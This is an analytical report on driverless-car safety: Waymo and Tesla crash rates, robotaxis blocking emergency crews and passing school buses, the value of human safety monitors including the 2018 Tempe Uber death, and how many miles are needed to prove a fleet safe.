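A limited trial in a city such as Boston could go a long way toward showing whether driverless cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Atlanta's results became statistically significant by 5.4 million miles, about what 90 cars would cover in a year at Waymo's usual pace. The city, the company and an outside researcher could agree on the human benchmark before the trial, so that nobody could choose a more favorable one afterward. Serious injuries and deaths would take much longer to measure,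 so Boston would have to rely on combined results from many cities for those.

Researchers would need to compare crashes in snow separately. The company would report its miles and crashes on snowy days, and researchers would compare them with human crashes on the same days, using traffic counts to estimate how much people drove. The company would also have to report when it kept its cars parked. Otherwise the human benchmark would include the worst winter days, when the robotaxis weren't running, and the robotaxis would look safer than they are. If the company always parked its cars when it snowed, the city could limit the permit to the weather in which the trial tested them.

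## Harms that crash counts leave out

A driverless car can do harm without hitting anything, for example by holding up an ambulance or blocking a street during a power outage. Federal crash data usually omit such incidents, so crash rates can't be used to judge how often they happen. City officials, school districts and reporters have documented several serious cases, nearly all involving Waymo, but nobody has published a rate that would allow a fair comparison with human drivers.

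### Why a blocked fire engine isn't a crash

NHTSA's reporting order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. If a robotaxi delays a fire engine by ten minutes without hitting anything, the order doesn't require a report, even if someone dies in the fire. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus appears in the data only if it hits a child or contributes to some other collision.

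In 2026 NHTSA rejected requests to widen the order. It kept the definition of a crash and declined to require reports of near misses, which it said in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) would add to companies' paperwork. It also declined to collect fleet mileage, saying the order is an early-warning system for defects and not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

The order may serve that purpose without covering these incidents. NHTSA can also open an investigation after learning about a fault from complaints or the news, as it did with Waymo and school buses. But news reports can't show how often something happens. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may give critics another chance to ask for more data.

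### The San Francisco power outage of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for an answer. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars sat at intersections.

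According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave state regulators, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent time in the affected area. Together they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help, or about two per car. Several accounts mistake these stops for cars and say that around 1,500 or 1,600 Waymos stalled. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of them, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic signals.

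The city's count of harm is much smaller but more worrying. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and at least three Waymos got in the way of emergency services, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. In January, Waymo told regulators that it knew of two cars first responders had moved, and that the outage raised no safety issue for them to address in their current rulemaking. At a city hearing in March, it apologized for the disruption. It declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car.

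Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests from cars about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. It says it has given its emergency hotline staff more training. There is no public sign that the backlog has recurred, but there may not have been another outage big enough to test these changes.

### The traffic jams of July 4, 2026

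Six months later, Waymos blocked San Francisco's streets again when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks. Reports of stalled Waymos reached the city's emergency center more than two hours before the show, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Several had run out of battery in the traffic, and tow trucks couldn't get to them. Clearing those cars took about two hours, and some drivers were stuck behind Waymos for more than three hours.

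Dozens of Waymo robotaxis stalled on July 4, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reported that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks show, and that the gridlock trapped city shuttle buses. At least two Waymos drove over exploding fireworks, and one of them caught fire. Under the federal order, the fire probably counts as a crash because the car hit something and was damaged, but the gridlock doesn't.

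Waymo had prepared for the event by placing an employee in the emergency center, agreeing to limit where riders could hail its cars, and having a team ready to drive stuck cars away manually. Afterwards it said that "a number of factors" had caused the trouble and that its cars had contributed to congestion, but it did not publicly name a specific fix. It also said its cars had successfully served other big events, including World Cup games.

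A crowd that size would have caused long delays without any robotaxis, and nobody has estimated how much of the delay Waymo's cars caused. But these cars sat in the road until a tow truck arrived, whereas a human driver with a nearly flat battery can pull into a driveway or ask someone for help.

### The ambulance in Austin

On March 1, 2026, a gunman opened fire outside a bar in downtown Austin. As ambulances headed to the scene, a Waymo stopped across Nueces Street and blocked one of them. According to The Dallas Express, Waymo said the car was on its way to pick up a rider when it detected a blocked road and began a U-turn, which the ambulance's arrival interrupted. Natario (2026) reported in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* that the car obstructed the street for more than a minute and the ambulance turned around to find another route. A police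 officer got in and moved the car.

A second blockage the same night got less attention. Four or five Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe streets, with ambulances backing up behind them. A fire chief told city council members that firefighters and police tried for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, to wave the cars on, according to The Austin Chronicle. The cars moved only after someone reached Waymo's remote staff. City officials had expected the company to keep its cars about 1,000 feet from the scene, but it set up a much smaller zone, and did so too late.

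Emergency officials don't believe the first blockage hurt anyone. Other crews reached the victims within 57 seconds, and more than 20 units responded, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. A blockage during a smaller emergency could do more harm, because the blocked ambulance might be the only one coming.

Waymo gave the city a confidential account of the incident and of the improvements it planned, so outsiders can't tell what it changed. Austin police had noticed self-driving cars having trouble with hand signals as early as July 2023, and in October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck on it. The problems continued after March. In a July letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" over several months of driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters, and rejected the industry's habit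 of calling these situations rare "edge cases". NHTSA's current leadership strongly supports self-driving cars, which gives the criticism more weight.

### Stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. In November, Austin's school district told Waymo that its bus cameras had recorded 19 cases of the same offense, one of them moments after a student had crossed in front of the car. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

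Waymo traced some of the incidents to a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo updated the software on November 17 and said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school, and Texas law does not allow Austin to require it.

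The violations continued, and by mid-January the district had counted 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). A second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), opened its own investigation on January 23.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary account of a violation on January 12, suggests why the software update wasn't enough. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The employee made the immediate mistake, although better software might not have needed to send the question.

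The repairs may still have helped. In its report on an April 29 council meeting, the Austin Chronicle said the district had issued "at least 25" citations since August. If that figure was up to date, the cars had committed very few violations after January, compared with 19 in the first few months of the school year. But citations may not match recorded violations exactly, and violations could also have fallen because Waymos were meeting fewer buses.

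### One fault in every car

Waymo's cars run much the same software and rely on the same remote staff, so an unusual event can affect hundreds of them at once. Human drivers make their mistakes separately. When a traffic light fails, some drivers hesitate too long and others barge through, but a thousand of them won't all stop and wait for a response from the same office.

The outage shows how this can happen even when the software usually works. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars normally send 20, so every car gets a quick answer. If a blackout raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 requests a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front. Hundreds of cars are now standing in the road, even though they drive as well as they did before the blackout.

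Stopped cars can also trap the cars behind them. Sam Gebler, who leads San Francisco's firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first Waymo in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Companies disclose little about their remote staff, so outsiders can't judge how much spare staff capacity a company has for such an event. After an investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the industry "deeply opaque" about its reliance on remote staff and asked NHTSA to look into it.

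The compensating advantage is that one repair can reach every car. Waymo could send its whole fleet new instructions for blackouts within a few weeks, while no government could retrain all of San Francisco's drivers that quickly. Koopman told The New York Times, in the article The Star republished, that Waymo has responded to unfamiliar situations by handing them to remote staff instead of fixing the underlying problem. That describes the original design well, but the blackout repair makes cars send fewer requests to those staff. It also removes a check Waymo had added for safety, so the company should watch whether its cars crash more at dark signals.

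A repair also has to address the right cause, and the school-bus case shows that a company can announce a fix too early. Waymo issued three recalls between December 2025 and August 2026, including one for cars that drove into flooded roads, compared with three in the previous 22 months. The company says that unusual incidents are becoming less frequent as it expands. That could be true, because its fleet has grown so much, but the number of recalls can't confirm or refute it, since one recall may cover a single odd event or a fault that caused hundreds of incidents.

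### Rules for emergencies

California has tried to reduce these harms without banning the cars. Its 2026 regulations, which partly carry out a 2024 state law, AB 1777, set time limits for companies during emergencies. Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a similar national bill, the *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*, on July 28, 2026. The table compares the California DMV's summary of its rules with the text of the bill.

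| Subject | California's rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Answering emergency crews | Within 30 seconds | Within 30 seconds, at any hour |
| Clearing a closed area | The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes | Cars must comply within two minutes, but may keep driving to get out |
| Length of a closure | As long as the incident lasts | Up to 72 hours, and officials can extend it |
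| Moving a stuck car | Crews must have access to a manual override | The transportation secretary must set a minimum standard within two years |
| Status | Approved in April 2026, with some parts phased in later | Introduced; apparently not passed |

The bill would also make companies publish instructions for moving, disabling and towing each vehicle and for getting people out of it. Once the secretary's standard was final, companies would have a year to meet it and could ask for another year for cars already on the road. Waymo supports the bill, and San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, said many of its measures are already in place there, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The bill would probably matter more in a city such as Austin, which has to rely on a company's cooperation.

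The time limits would help much more in some of the documented cases than in others. A two-minute rule might have kept more Waymos away from the Austin shooting. A 30-second rule would have helped San Francisco's dispatchers, who once waited almost an hour for Waymo to respond during the outage. But a company that answers the phone immediately may still be unable to move a car with a dead battery, and none of these rules would stop a car from passing a school bus.

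After July 4, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California to make companies prove through tests and exercises that they can cope with a major event and quickly remove disabled cars, according to EVWire. Koopman made a similar demand after the outage. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he said that if a company mishandles a blackout, regulators should require proof that it can handle an earthquake. To test for the failure that matters most here, officials could run a drill in which a company simulates thousands of simultaneous requests and measures how long its cars would wait.

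The bill's closure provision could be open to abuse. Officials could extend a 72-hour closure if they decided that driverless cars posed "an ongoing safety hazard" in the area. A city that considered the cars dangerous everywhere might try to renew the closure indefinitely, which would amount to a ban. A court might well object, but a limit on renewals would be clearer.

### What single cases can show

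One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and it often reveals the cause. The NTSB needed only one video and a record of the remote exchange to find a weakness that a crash rate based on 271 million miles had not revealed. But one case can't show how common the failure is or whether human drivers do better.

In the same NTSB report, five of the six vehicles that passed that bus in Austin were ordinary passenger vehicles. There are far more human drivers than Waymos on the road, so these counts don't show which group is worse. To compare the two, a researcher would need to know how many stopped buses each group met. For Waymo, 24 illegal passes would be one failure per 100 encounters if its cars met 2,400 stopped buses, but one per 1,000 if they met 24,000. Waymo could count its encounters from its own records, and bus cameras could supply a sample for human drivers. Without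 those numbers, nobody outside the company can check its claim to be better than people.

Dispatchers could record every vehicle that delays an emergency crew and how long the delay lasts. The records would include cars with drivers, because people also double-park in front of fire stations and stall in intersections. A city could then compare minutes of delay per million miles for robotaxis and other cars.

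California requires some of the necessary reporting. In November 2024 the CPUC began requiring companies to report when their cars get stuck (CPUC 2024). But Waymo claims confidentiality for the fleet-wide data in its regular reports, and it released the outage figures voluntarily. The DMV's new rules also require companies to report immobilized vehicles and miles traveled. A raw count of stops isn't enough, because a two-minute wait at a curb would count the same as one in front of an ambulance. The reports would need to include where the car stopped, for how long and whether it delayed anyone.

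Rep. Kevin Mullin's AV Safety Data Act, a federal bill from 2025, would require companies to report their mileage and unplanned stops, including stops that block emergency vehicles. His office says this would allow comparisons of companies' safety rates. The bill would provide the data that NHTSA declined to collect in May, although cities would still have to supply the figures for human drivers.

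Until then, the known cases give only a rough sense of scale. None of the incidents described here is confirmed to have caused a death or serious injury, although officials have not said what happened to the patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. Everyday obstruction would cancel that benefit only if it hurt many more people than anyone has documented. The risk in a major earthquake is harder to judge, because a fleet several times larger than today's could block streets just when thousands of people needed help, and years of ordinary driving would give little warning of it.

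## Whether a human in the driver's seat makes the car safer

The Boston and Minneapolis proposals are based on the assumption that a person in the driver's seat can prevent crashes. That is probably true while a system makes frequent mistakes. As the system improves, the person has less to correct and tends to pay less attention, so the benefit shrinks. A person on board helps more reliably when the car has stopped in the wrong place, because moving it doesn't require anyone to react within seconds.

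### Noticing a rare mistake in time

Software and people make different mistakes, so a car with both should crash less than a car with either alone. Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the safety operator catches nine out of ten. The car then has one uncorrected mistake every 100,000 miles. This assumes the operator stays just as alert when mistakes become rare.

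Research on automation suggests that a human in the driver's seat may not make the car safer. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviewed studies of air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, and found that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail. It says of monitoring automation for failures that "humans are very poor at this task".

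In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers did several flight-simulator tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82 percent when its reliability varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they did well in both conditions. That is encouraging for safety operators, who shouldn't be doing anything else, but the automation in the experiment failed every few minutes, so the result may not hold for cars that fail less often.

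A good robotaxi rarely fails. A monitor who rode 80 miles per shift for 250 shifts a year would travel 20,000 miles a year and, at Waymo's current rate, be in an injury crash about once every 75 years. Smaller mistakes would be more common, but most shifts would still pass with nothing to correct.

The operator also has to act quickly. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies of automated driving, Zhang and colleagues found that people took just under three seconds on average to take over, and longer if they were holding a phone or tablet. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 130 feet in that time. In many of those studies the car warned the driver, but a safety operator gets no warning if the software doesn't detect its own mistake. An operator who is already watching the road with a foot over the brake can react faster.

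### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator in the driver's seat killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to AZPM. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction of the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down toward her phone |
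| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected the woman, about 350 feet away |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have seen her |
| About 2 | Full braking could still have stopped the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent but held back from braking |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away |

The operator had been streaming a video on her phone for the whole trip and had spent nearly a third of it looking down. Earlier that night, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A person in the driver's seat could have prevented this death, but requiring an operator did not ensure that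 she watched the road.

Uber had also weakened the car's other protections because it was relying on the operator. It had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which interfered with Uber's radar. It had programmed its software to wait a second before responding to an emergency that required hard braking, partly so the operator could take over. If the crash was unavoidable by then, the software wouldn't brake hard even to reduce the impact. Later tests suggested that a standard Volvo might have avoided hitting the woman or slowed down considerably first. A rule requiring a human monitor could make cars less safe in the same way if companies treat the monitor as a substitute for a safety feature.

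Uber also supervised its operators poorly. Five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. When it resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed cameras that sent an immediate alert if the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB asked states to require companies to have a plan for operator inattention before they test.

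One crash at a badly run testing program isn't enough to tell how often operators miss things, but it does show that a city needs to require more than a licensed person with access to the controls. The city could also require gaze cameras, short shifts and working emergency brakes, but requiring a second person in every car would double a labor cost that companies already call prohibitive.

### What test fleets show

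Waymo's early testing provides better evidence that operators can help. Waymo drove most of its first 20 million miles with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). When an operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened if nobody had. In about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, the cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations predicted 29 more. On those figures, the operators prevented about 60 percent of the contacts that would otherwise have happened.

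The estimate depends on Waymo's assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. It is also based on 2019 software, which made more mistakes for operators to catch than a mature system would. Still, unlike most comparisons of crash rates, it measures what a rule requiring a human monitor is supposed to achieve.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, by Chen and Shladover, compares crash rates in San Francisco for human Uber drivers, supervised test cars and driverless cars. The next table gives the figures.

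| Fleet | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber cars with human drivers | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Test cars with safety operators | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 1.0 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 0.5 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless commercial service | 0.3 million | 17 | 63.9 |

The supervised cars crashed about as often as the Uber drivers, so software with a human supervisor wasn't obviously safer than a human driver. But the supervised cars may have done better than the table shows, because their companies had to report even slight damage, while some Uber drivers probably didn't report minor crashes. The supervised cars' crashes were also less likely to involve a reported injury (16 percent, compared with 24 percent for Uber).

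An operator could have done little about many of the 145 crashes, since the test car was standing still in half of them. In 26 crashes, some of which may be in that half, the operator took over just before the collision, too late to prevent it. The data leave out every case in which an operator took over in time, because there was no crash to report.

Waymo's driverless cars crashed slightly less often than the supervised fleet, and Cruise's crashed about four times as often. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of removing the human operator, because the supervised figure combines several companies. Waymo's 14 crashes are also consistent with a true rate of about 8 to 24 crashes per million miles.

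Even within one company, supervised and driverless cars usually run different software or drive different routes. A company removes the operator once it trusts a version of the software on particular streets, and keeps operators in cars that are testing newer software or learning a harder route. If the supervised cars crash more, the reason may be the route or the software rather than the operator. Jang treats every software release as a change in the risk that an insurer covers, so last year's supervised miles may not reflect how safe the car is with its current software.

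### Tesla's monitors

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with human monitors on board, and began removing them on January 22, 2026. It is hard to tell from the results with and without monitors whether they made the cars safer.

Tesla's cars, with monitors on board, had 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 paid miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026). Waymo's cars, with nobody on board to correct them, had one every 98,600 miles in a late-2025 comparison by TechSpot. So a monitor doesn't guarantee a better record than a driverless car's. But Tesla's monitors could still have prevented many crashes, since its software could be much worse than Waymo's.

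Grzelewski describes Tesla's crash rate as nearly four times that of human drivers, but many of these crashes were trivial. EVwire reports that the first 17 happened at an average of 5.9 miles per hour, and that in several of them someone else hit a stopped Tesla. Injury labels can also mislead. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a "hospitalization" case in which a car drove over a pothole at 29 miles per hour and a rider later reported seeking medical care.

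*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 19 robotaxi crashes with monitors and 24 without them through September 2026. It estimates that the cars drove nearly 2 million miles without monitors, which works out to about one crash every 80,000 miles. By that measure, the cars crashed less often after the monitors left.

But if the earlier estimate of 380,000 driverless miles by late July is right, the nine of the 24 crashes that happened by the end of July would amount to one every 42,000 miles, a worse rate than with monitors. The other 15 would have happened over about 1.6 million miles in two months, or one every 107,000 miles. Either Tesla's fleet grew very fast and its crash rate fell, or the two mileage figures count different things.

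The monitored and driverless cars also drove in different places. Electrek (2026) reported that in March, about 35 cars in Austin had monitors, while the single unsupervised car stayed in a small part of the service area. Similarly, Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the newer Cybercab's four driverless crashes all happened in Austin, while its four supervised crashes were spread across Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah.

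Electrek assumed in March that Tesla's monitors were preventing crashes and that the software would do worse without them. This is plausible, but Tesla hasn't published how often the monitors stepped in. Electrek also says each monitor had a finger on a kill switch, which can stop a car but can't steer it around a cyclist. The Minneapolis ordinance would have given monitors full controls, so Tesla's service would be an imperfect test of the ordinance even with that data.

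### Stuck cars and remote staff

A person on board would have helped in some of the incidents that crash counts leave out. In the San Francisco blackout, someone in the driver's seat could have driven a stranded Waymo away. In Austin, a monitor could have seen the ambulance coming and moved the car out of its way. Neither task requires constant vigilance, because an occupant would notice that the car had stopped in traffic. The occupant also wouldn't have to wait for remote staff while hundreds of other cars needed help.

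Remote assistants can do some of an on-board monitor's work with far fewer people. A typical Waymo car in California stops for remote help less than once a day, so a monitor in the car would spend almost the whole shift waiting.

| Problem | Person in the driver's seat | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| The car is about to hit someone | Can brake or steer if paying attention | Usually too late |
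| The car is unsure at a dark traffic signal | Can decide immediately | Can answer, unless too many cars ask at once |
| The car is blocking an ambulance | Can drive it away | Can suggest a way out if the car can still move |
| A police officer gives directions | Can listen and comply | Can talk to the officer if the call gets through |

Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which someone elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates. Tesla has used remote driving, and five of its crash reports describe a remote operator hitting something. In July 2025, one operator drove a car over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. Another hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour in January 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, describes two more crashes from August, in which cars touched a parked SUV at 0.4 miles per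 hour and a dumpster at about 1 mile per hour.

Every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Lambert stresses, but crash reports wouldn't include the takeovers that went well. Electrek (2026) acknowledged in July that nobody outside Tesla can calculate a failure rate, because the company doesn't disclose how often remote operators step in.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in both the fence and barricade crashes. The monitors had asked for remote help instead of driving the car themselves. A city that wants monitors to clear blocked streets would therefore need to make sure that companies train and allow them to drive the car.

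Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 crash reports, and Motorhead found none in which a remote operator was driving at the time. Waymo's remote staff can still give bad advice, as the employee in Michigan did in response to a car's query about a stopped school bus. But a car that keeps control of its own steering and brakes can act to avoid hitting something it detects, whatever the staff advise.

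A company could also station crews around the city to collect stuck cars. Waymo included such a team in its July 4 preparations. Crews cost much less than a monitor in every car, but they can get caught in the same traffic. *When Stopping Fails*, a 2026 paper on human-interactive autonomous driving, looks at letting people interact with a car that has stopped somewhere unsafe. If police could direct a stopped car themselves, they wouldn't always need to reach the company first.

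### When a monitor stops being useful

A human monitor makes a self-driving car safer only if they prevent more crashes than they cause. They can cause crashes because they are ordinary drivers whenever they take the wheel. The monitor breaks even when the software's rate of dangerous mistakes equals the rate of injury crashes the monitor adds, divided by the share of those mistakes the monitor catches.

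No company has published how many crashes human monitors cause or prevent in a mature robotaxi. Suppose monitors drive 1 percent of the miles and have injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers, 3.8 per million miles. They would add about 0.04 injury crashes per million miles overall. If they caught half of the software's dangerous mistakes, they would make the car safer only if the software alone would cause more than about 0.08 injury crashes per million miles. If boredom reduced their catch rate to 10 percent, that threshold would rise to about 0.4 per million miles.

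Waymo may already be somewhere in that range. It has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, but other drivers cause most of its crashes. The Insurance Institute attributed 10 of 64 to Waymo's cars. At that share, a monitor could prevent about 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, so an attentive monitor would help slightly, while a bored one would cause more crashes than they prevented. The true figure could be higher, since a monitor might also avoid some crashes that other drivers cause.

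The cost becomes hard to justify well before that point. At the earlier estimate of $1.50 per mile, monitors cost $1.5 million per million miles. If a city were willing to have companies spend $1 million to prevent each injury crash, monitors would have to prevent 1.5 of them per million miles. If monitors caught half of the software's mistakes, the software alone would have to cause about three injury crashes per million miles, which is not much better than a human driver. On these assumptions, a monitor makes sense for a system that is still about as dangerous as a human driver or worse, but makes little sense for one with Waymo's record.

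### A trial that could settle it

The best test would use one company's cars with the same software, on the same streets and at the same hours. Each day, the company would put monitors in the driver's seats of half the cars, chosen at random, and leave those seats empty in the rest. An outside researcher would count crashes, near misses and minutes of blocked traffic in both groups.

For Waymo, such a trial would need about 70 million miles per group, or 1,200 cars driving for a year, to have a good chance of detecting a 50 percent drop in injury crashes. The monitors alone would cost more than $100 million. A newcomer might have 12 reported crashes of any kind per million miles, about the rate Motorhead's figures imply for driverless Teslas. Its trial would need only about 4 million miles per group, or 70 cars driving for a year. Most of those crashes would be minor, so the trial would provide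 less evidence about serious injuries.

Researchers could measure how many mistakes monitors catch by testing them on a closed track, which would cost much less and wouldn't put the public at risk. Monitors would ride for days or weeks in a car that was occasionally made to fail to brake for a dummy. Some would face a fault every hour, others one a week. If the monitors who faced one a week missed most of them, a city would have good reason to drop its monitor rule once a company's software failed that rarely. If they still caught nearly all of them, Waymo would have a harder time arguing that monitors add nothing to safety.

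## How restrictions change the driving data that accumulates

Companies use driving data to show that their cars are safe and to improve the software, and a restriction can affect these two uses very differently. For example, a rule requiring a person in the car still lets a company record every street in a city, but not how the car drives alone. Because serious crashes are rare, a company needs a great many miles to show that its cars are safe. Improving the software depends more on the variety of situations the cars encounter, and simulation can provide some of those.

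### How many miles it takes to prove that a car is safe

Suppose a car has a certain kind of crash at a steady rate of r per mile. Its chance of driving one mile without such a crash is 1 − r. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. A regulator who wants 95 percent confidence that a car's rate is below r needs a clean record so long that a car at rate r would manage it only 5 percent of the time. Writing C for the confidence level and solving for the distance gives this formula:

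miles = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

At 95 percent confidence, the required mileage is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the rate per mile. The same rule gave the 3,000 school-bus encounters in the earlier example.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied the formula to road deaths. Americans died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance also depends on how much confidence the regulator requires. At 50 percent, which carmakers sometimes accept for individual parts, it would be about 64 million miles, and at 99 percent about 420 million.

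Those are minimum distances, because they assume that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human one would have to drive about 11 billion miles for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For a 5 percent improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. If the fleet's true death rate were 80 percent below the human rate, about 580 million miles would probably be enough.

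Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo's fleet now drives that far in about two days. It could grow that large only because several states let it carry passengers before anyone had proof of how its cars affected traffic deaths.

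A post on the engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that RAND's method ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. It proposes asking how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had from their designs and tests. This approach is more realistic and can reduce the distance a company needs to drive, but the regulator then has to decide how much to trust the earlier evidence, which usually comes from the company. The post also defends simple calculations like RAND's as a way to expose claims of great safety based on far too little evidence.

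### What Waymo's 271 million miles establish

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 almost match RAND's figure, but they don't prove the safety claim that RAND's formula would support. The formula applies only to a record with no deaths, and any of Waymo's three serious crashes may have been fatal. RAND's rate for human drivers also includes freeways, rural roads, trucks and motorcycles, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

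The Insurance Institute's figure for human drivers in Waymo's cities is a fairer standard. Those drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would have been enough to show, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that Waymo's rate is lower, and Waymo has driven twice as far. If one of its three serious crashes was fatal, the confidence would still be about 98 percent. If two or three were fatal, it would fall below 95 percent.

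Waymo has driven enough miles to establish that its cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than its human benchmark. At the human rate of 0.21 crashes per million miles, the formula requires about 14 million miles without such a crash, and Waymo has driven 19 times that distance.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Jang found three versions, running on two generations of Waymo's system, in federal crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026. Waymo's published totals don't show how far each version drove. Some of the 271 million miles date from 2020, so the total is weaker evidence about Waymo's current software than about its overall record.

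A large fleet can partly solve this problem. Waymo drove roughly 6 million miles a week in late November 2026. At that rate, if the whole fleet ran one software version, it could cover 14 million miles in about two and a half weeks. A company with 200 cars would need about a year and would probably have changed its software several times by then. Capping a fleet therefore makes it harder to check each new version on the road, though it also limits how many people a bad version can hurt.

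### What a test in Washington could have shown

The failed D.C. bill would have required 75,000 driverless miles before a company could apply to carry paying passengers. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas it serves have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.28 per 75,000 miles. A driverless car with twice that rate would average 0.57 injury crashes during the test, and would have about a 57 percent chance (e^(−0.57)) of finishing it without one.

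A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would finish the test without an injury crash about 75 percent of the time, and one with Waymo's injury-crash rate would do so about 95 percent of the time. The city would therefore learn little from a clean test about which kind of car it had. It would learn even less if human drivers in Washington have fewer injury crashes than in Waymo's benchmark. The test would still catch a disastrous system, since a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would finish without an injury crash only about 6 percent of the time.

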